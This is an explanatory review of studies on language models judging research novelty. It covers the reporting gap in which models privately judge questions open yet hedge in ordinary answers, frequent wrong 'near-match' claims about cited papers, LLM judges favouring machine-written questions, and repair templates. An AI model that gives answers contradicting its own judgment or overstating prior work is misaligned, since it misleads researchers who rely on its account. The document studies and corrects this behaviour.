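| System | Own search: judged unstudied | Said so plainly | Gap | Same papers: judged unstudied | Said so plainly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 | 95% | 30% | 65 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 | 100% | 57% | 43 |
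| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 | 82% | 38% | 45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 | 85% | 42% | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 | 98% | 75% | 22 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 | 95% | 72% | 22 |

A tester should report both shares as well as the gap. Opus and Luna have the same gap when they use their own searches, but Luna classified every question correctly, while Opus wrongly classified nine as already studied.

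The average gap was still 40 points when the systems received identical papers, so that gap can't be due to some systems finding closer work than others. However, the shared papers were the ones Astra had found, and Astra's share of plain answers rose from 8% to 30% when it received them as a list instead of searching. The 90-point figure therefore depends partly on how the test was run, for reasons the study doesn't explain. Repeating the same prompt also changed the average share of hedged answers by 6.7 points, so small differences between systems mean little.

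The problem occurs in only one direction. When a paper had already answered a question and the model had that paper, 88% to 100% of ordinary answers plainly reported that the question had been answered. Of five phrasings that Zyskind tried on Astra and Sonnet, asking whether the question is novel was the most natural and produced the largest gaps (98 and 82 points).

### When hedging is a mistake

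A forced "no" means only that the model estimates the chance of an earlier study at below 50%. With the shared papers, Astra's average estimate was 25%. A careful colleague with that estimate would also hedge, so some of the gap may be reasonable caution.

Zyskind has some evidence against this reading from a second set of questions. He took questions that published papers had answered and changed one or two core parts (the setting, method, outcome or study design) or moved the question to a distant field. He kept the altered versions only if searches found no paper that answered them. He also replaced real names in some questions with invented ones. On this set, the models sometimes put the chance of an earlier study at 10% or less. Even then, 127 of 210 ordinary answers suggested that earlier work had answered some or all of the question.

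"Some" is still a loose word, since earlier work nearly always answers part of an open question. The clearest errors are in how the answers described individual papers. Zyskind graded each cited paper on a five-point scale:

| Grade | How much of the question the paper covers |
|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated |
| 1 | Same topic only |
| 2 | More than one core part is different |
| 3 | Every core part matches except one |
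| 4 | A full answer |

He compared the grade the answer implied with one from GPT-6 Astra, which read the paper without seeing the answer. He counted a description that implied a 3 or 4 as a near-match claim, and he counted the claim as wrong if GPT-6 Astra's grade was 2 or lower. On the questions from accepted papers, 34 of 43 near-match claims were wrong. When the systems later checked those papers one at a time, usually with the full text, they rejected 31 of the 34.

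Astra is an odd choice of grader because its own ordinary answers hedged the most. But even without its claims, the other systems rejected 25 of 28 wrong claims. The error rate is less certain. With identical papers, 26 of 38 claims were wrong, and the 95% interval runs from 38% to 100%.

The share of near-match claims that are wrong also depends on how much close work exists. In the altered questions, some papers differed from the question in several parts, and three systems described roughly a fifth of these as near matches. Suppose a system cites ten such papers and one that is close. It will describe about two of the ten as near matches, so about two of its three near-match claims will be wrong. If there is no close paper, all of its near-match claims will be wrong. The newer a question is, the less a researcher can trust a claim that somebody has nearly answered it.

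Nearly half of the hedging comes from the closest paper alone. When Zyskind replaced it in the prompt with one that shared only the topic, the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%, while the systems still judged 91% of the questions open. Astra's share of hedged answers fell from 70% to 18%. The Anthropic models changed much less, probably because they remembered most of the papers removed from the prompt.

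This could be a particular problem for questions that models propose, because about half of them connect separate lines of work, as Chen and colleagues found. Such a question has a closely related paper in each line. Zyskind cites a case in which a model dismissed a new combination after finding its components in separate papers.

### Stronger models hedge more

Zyskind also gave 22 models, including some older ones, the same 120 questions and papers. Models that scored higher on a general capability index judged more accurately whether questions were open (correlation +0.65) and also had larger reporting gaps (correlation +0.81).

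Part of that second correlation comes from how the gap is calculated. Several older models wrongly judged open questions to be studied, so on those questions they had no correct verdict to leave unreported, which shrinks the gap or even makes it negative. Among the 16 current models, the correlation is +0.59, with an interval from +0.07 to +0.89. The share of answers that plainly called the accepted-paper questions open is a more direct measure, and it fell as capability rose (−0.75). A tester therefore shouldn't assume that the next model will fix the problem.

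The study doesn't settle why. Stronger models remember more papers, but the correlation barely changed after Zyskind adjusted for that.

### Repairing the answer

The models usually judge correctly when forced to, so Zyskind built a new answer from their judgments. A fixed template gives the yes-or-no verdict first, then what the closest paper leaves unanswered, according to the model's separate check of that paper, and then the other papers as related work. Astra's share of plain answers rose from 8% to 95%. With identical papers, the average across the six systems rose from 52% to 92%.

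Those gains are close to guaranteed, because the template prints the verdict. It also prints wrong verdicts, and Fable reached only 82% because it had misjudged the rest. A better test is whether the repair also works on questions that earlier papers have answered. Zyskind compared several repairs on 30 open and 30 studied questions. The table gives Astra's result first and Sonnet's second.

| Approach | Open questions plainly called open | Answering paper still in the answer |
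|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 3%, 47% | 100%, 97% |
| Template | 83%, 93% | 93%, 97% |
| Reworded request | 80%, 90% | 100%, 100% |
| Checking cited papers' abstracts | 57%, 50% | 73%, 100% |
| Checking cited papers' full texts | 90%, 87% | 100%, 100% |

The reworded request asks which published studies have addressed the question and what they found. It takes no extra work and did almost as well as the template. Checking abstracts is the worst option, since Astra dropped the paper containing the answer for eight of the 30 questions that had already been studied. In those cases, a researcher would have repeated an existing study.

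Telling the model to state its verdict first in a single ordinary answer helped less. The share of plain answers rose only from 52% to 63%, because the later paragraphs still implied that the earlier work had covered most of the question.

### What the 40 questions leave out

Having only 40 questions matters less for Astra's gap of 90 points, which has a margin of error of about ten, than for ranking the systems. The questions also all come from one conference on language models, a field where new papers appear on arXiv within days and a search of arXiv covers most of the work. A search for a clinical question has to cover paywalled journals, trial registers and theses, and nobody has run this test on clinical questions.

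Models also labelled the answers. On the accepted-paper questions with identical papers, the two labellers agreed on only 78% of answers before a third judgment settled the rest. Some labels may therefore be wrong, but not enough to remove the gap. Even if every disputed answer had really been a plain one and had been labelled otherwise, the average gap would have been about 18 points instead of 40.

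The evidence on harm is weaker still, because other models played the part of the researcher. When an answer didn't plainly call the question open, these models advised pursuing the project but explaining what it adds in 84% of cases, compared with 23% when the answer did. They advised dropping the project after only one of 240 answers. Explaining what a study adds is good advice for almost any project, so the experiment shows little more than a change in tone. Human researchers, particularly students, might be easier to discourage.

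Reviewers can miss earlier work, but Zyskind's choice of questions is a bigger problem. All 40 are open as far as anyone knows, so a model that always answered "no" when asked whether a question had already been answered would be right every time. The test therefore can't measure how often a model makes the mistake researchers fear most, which is saying "no" when an overlooked paper has answered the question.

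Zyskind took 40 questions that papers had answered and left the answering paper out of the list. Astra still judged the question studied 92% of the time when it recalled the paper, but only 21% of the time for the 14 papers it didn't recall. Sonnet did about as badly. The reliability of a model's judgment that a question is still open therefore depends on how good the search was, especially for recent work.

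Suppose that papers have already answered 30 out of 100 proposed questions. If the search finds the answering paper for 24 of them, the model will judge those correctly. It might recognize a quarter of the other six from memory as already studied, which leaves 4.5 that it wrongly calls open. If it also judges 95% of the 70 open questions correctly, about 6% of the questions it calls open will already have been answered. If the search finds only half of the answering papers, the figure is 14%. The 30 is a guess, but research agents have missed half of the relevant papers in other tests, so 14% is plausible.

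### Predicting reviewers' grades for novelty

Any question becomes open if it is specific enough. For example, nobody has studied napping among the nurses of one particular hospital on Tuesdays, but that doesn't make it worth studying. So we need a separate test of whether an open question is worth studying.

Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, built the benchmark RINoBench from novelty grades that peer reviewers had already given. They collected 6,410 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR from 2022 and 2023 and kept those whose novelty grades were within a point of each other. After further checks, 1,381 remained. A language model condensed each paper into a problem, an aim and an approach. The model being tested grades each idea from 1 (everything in it already exists) to 5 (it may open new directions), given the titles and abstracts of about 25 papers that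 the submission cited.

GPT-5 scored highest of the seven models tested, with a macro-F1 of 17.2. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. GPT-5 scored 0 on grades 1 and 5, which it almost never gave correctly, and 16.7, 32.2 and 37.3 on grades 2, 3 and 4.

Schopf and Färber don't compare these scores with simple guessing. The last two rows below give that comparison, calculated from the number of test ideas at each grade.

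| Grader | Macro-F1 | Average error, in grades |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.2 | 0.93 |
| o3 | 16.2 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.5 | 1.04 |
| A grade picked at random | 18.5 | 1.44 |
| Always grade 3 | 9.6 | 0.86 |

Random grades would beat GPT-5 on macro-F1, and giving everything a 3 would beat it on average error. A grader can get an average error of about one grade just by giving middle grades, though Schopf and Färber read the average error as a sign that the models are only slightly off.

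The models had a harder task than the reviewers, who had read the whole paper, including its results. The reviewers' scales also combined "Novelty and Significance", so a novel idea with unimportant results could get a low grade. The models' written justifications looked much better than their grades, covering 75% to 90% of the reviewers' arguments by the benchmark's measure. That measure is lenient because it counts how many of the model's arguments the reviewers' text supports, so a model that makes the same point three ways gets credit three times.

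The systems' grades are somewhat informative. When Zyskind repeated the test with his six systems, they graded an idea that reviewers had given a 4 or 5 above one that reviewers had given a 1 or 2 about 68% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the six ever gave a 5, and their macro-F1 averaged 18.4. He raised it to 24.3 by averaging several models' estimates and learning from graded examples where to put the cutoffs between grades. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) gets 20.0 to 25.2 by reading the internal states of open models. Both methods are improvements, but they are still far too inaccurate to decide whether a project goes ahead.

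Contamination makes even these scores suspect. Zyskind's systems judged 58% of the top-graded ideas to be already studied, compared with 28% of the lowest-graded, probably because the best submissions became well-known papers that the models had read. A separate check suggested that the models recognized 72% of the top-graded ideas and 33% of the lowest-graded.

A novelty grade also can't replace asking whether a question has already been studied. Zyskind paired studied questions with versions altered to be open, and gave the models only papers on the same topic. The models assigned a higher probability of an earlier study to a studied question than to an open one 84% of the time. Their novelty grades ranked the two correctly 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

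### Language models as judges of novelty

Sinhahajari and colleagues tested judgments of the research question alone, without the finished paper that reviewers grade. They used 1,434 questions that a language model had reconstructed from 746 recent computer science papers. Six models read the earlier work behind each question and wrote five questions of their own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored every question from 0 to 3 on originality, whether it addressed a gap, and how non-obvious it was.

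Both judges rated GPT-5.5's best question less obvious than the published one in 27% of cases when they scored questions one at a time, and in 49% when they saw the questions together. Neither percentage is very informative by itself, because the best of five questions was compared with a single published one. If all six were equally good and the scores were random without ties, the best of the five would beat the published one 83% of the time.

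The comparison with people is more informative. In 50 cases, two specialists compared GPT-5.5's best question with the published one, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they found less obvious.

| Evaluator | Chose GPT-5.5's question | Chose the published question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Second specialist | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
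| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

The judges strongly prefer GPT-5.5's questions, while the first specialist strongly prefers the published authors' questions. The second specialist's preference could be due to chance. The setup may also exaggerate the disagreement, because GPT-5.5's best question was chosen from five. If it was chosen using the judges' own scores, that selection accounts for part of their preference.

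Sinhahajari and colleagues report that the specialists agreed with each other on 60% of the cases and with the judges on 22% to 40%. Kappa was only about 0.2 between specialists and about 0.05 between a specialist and a judge, so the specialists agreed little more than chance would predict on which individual questions were better. The judges' overall preference for the machine's questions is clearer, and it would mislead anyone who used an LLM judge to score a gap-finding system.

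The specialists had complained that the machine's questions stuck too closely to their sources. When asked about this, the judges found the published question less tied to its sources in 82% and 90% of the 50 cases. Sinhahajari and colleagues say that this matches the specialists' view of non-obviousness. It matches the specialists' overall preference, but in individual cases the judges agree with the second specialist no better than chance. Asking a judge a concrete question ("does this only extend one paper?") still seems more useful than asking whether something is novel.

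### Choosing between proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models choose the same open questions as experienced AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 experiment proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs. Researchers who hadn't taken part in the discussion agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other 18 models all scored within the range expected from guessing.

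Fable 5's lead may also be luck. On 92 pairs, a model with arbitrary preferences would typically score within five points of 50%, and the best of 19 such models would score about 60%. But Fable 5 improved steadily with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at the maximum, which suggests a real ability. It was also the only model that improved with more reasoning both in this test and in a version where models scored one proposal at a time.

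The human figure of 77% also needs care because it applies only to pairs where somebody saw a large difference. Before any discussion or filtering, the researchers agreed with each other on 53% of pairs, barely above chance. If a researcher asks one colleague to compare two decent proposals, another colleague might well give the opposite answer. Recordings of the discussions showed that one researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of the disagreements, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix both problems. Different expectations about what would work (23%) and different priorities (21%) are harder to settle.

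Baig and colleagues found two biases that hurt the models' judgments. As with other LLM judges, swapping the order of the two proposals shifted the models' preferences, by up to 25 percentage points. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same prompt, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain amounts to about three more correct judgments.

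A model that judges proposals poorly may still design good experiments. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight fixed problems in AI research and let them design one experiment after another, while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human expert, reaching the same result in less than half the computing time, although the interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient). The models could see their results and correct themselves. The test did not cover choosing a research question, where such feedback takes months.

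### A procedure for one question

The steps below use a question that follows from the invented study of night-shift nurses: does assigning naps during breaks reduce medication errors over a year?

1. **Write down the core parts.** Here they are the setting (night-shift nurses), the method (naps during breaks), the outcome (medication errors) and the design (a trial that assigns the naps). This keeps a model from treating a shared topic as a shared question.
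2. **Get a verdict.** In a new session with search, ask for yes or no, a probability, and the name of the study if the answer is yes. Don't ask whether the question is novel.
3. **Collect the closest papers separately.** In another session, ask which published studies have addressed the question and what they found. Then run the search again with the terms another field would use, such as "scheduled rest" or "fatigue countermeasures".
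4. **Check the closest papers one at a time.** Give the model one full text and the list of core parts, and ask which parts the paper covers. Read the passages it points to. If only the abstract is available, mark the paper as unchecked.
5. **Write the answer yourself, with the verdict first.** Then name the closest paper and what it leaves open.

Step 4 might produce a table like this one, with a second invented paper:

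| Paper | Setting | Method | Outcome | Design | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-long study of 412 nurses | Same | Same | Same | Nurses chose whether to nap | 3 |
| Trial of scheduled naps for truck drivers | Different | Same | Alertness, not errors | Same | 2 |

The table shows that nobody has assigned naps to nurses and counted their errors, which is what an introduction would need to say. An ordinary answer could easily miss this and say that these two papers largely settled the question. If the verdict in step 2 and the table disagree, the table is the better guide, and a "no" needs another search before it can be trusted. A probability of 30% is reason enough to keep looking for another afternoon.

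To judge whether the question is worth pursuing, two specialists should read the proposal separately and each write down a score and a reason before they talk. A model can help by listing objections, finding a missing comparison or suggesting a cheaper first experiment, but no decision should rest on its score for novelty or importance. If the specialists still disagree after talking, they should say what result would change their minds, since a small pilot study may be able to produce it.
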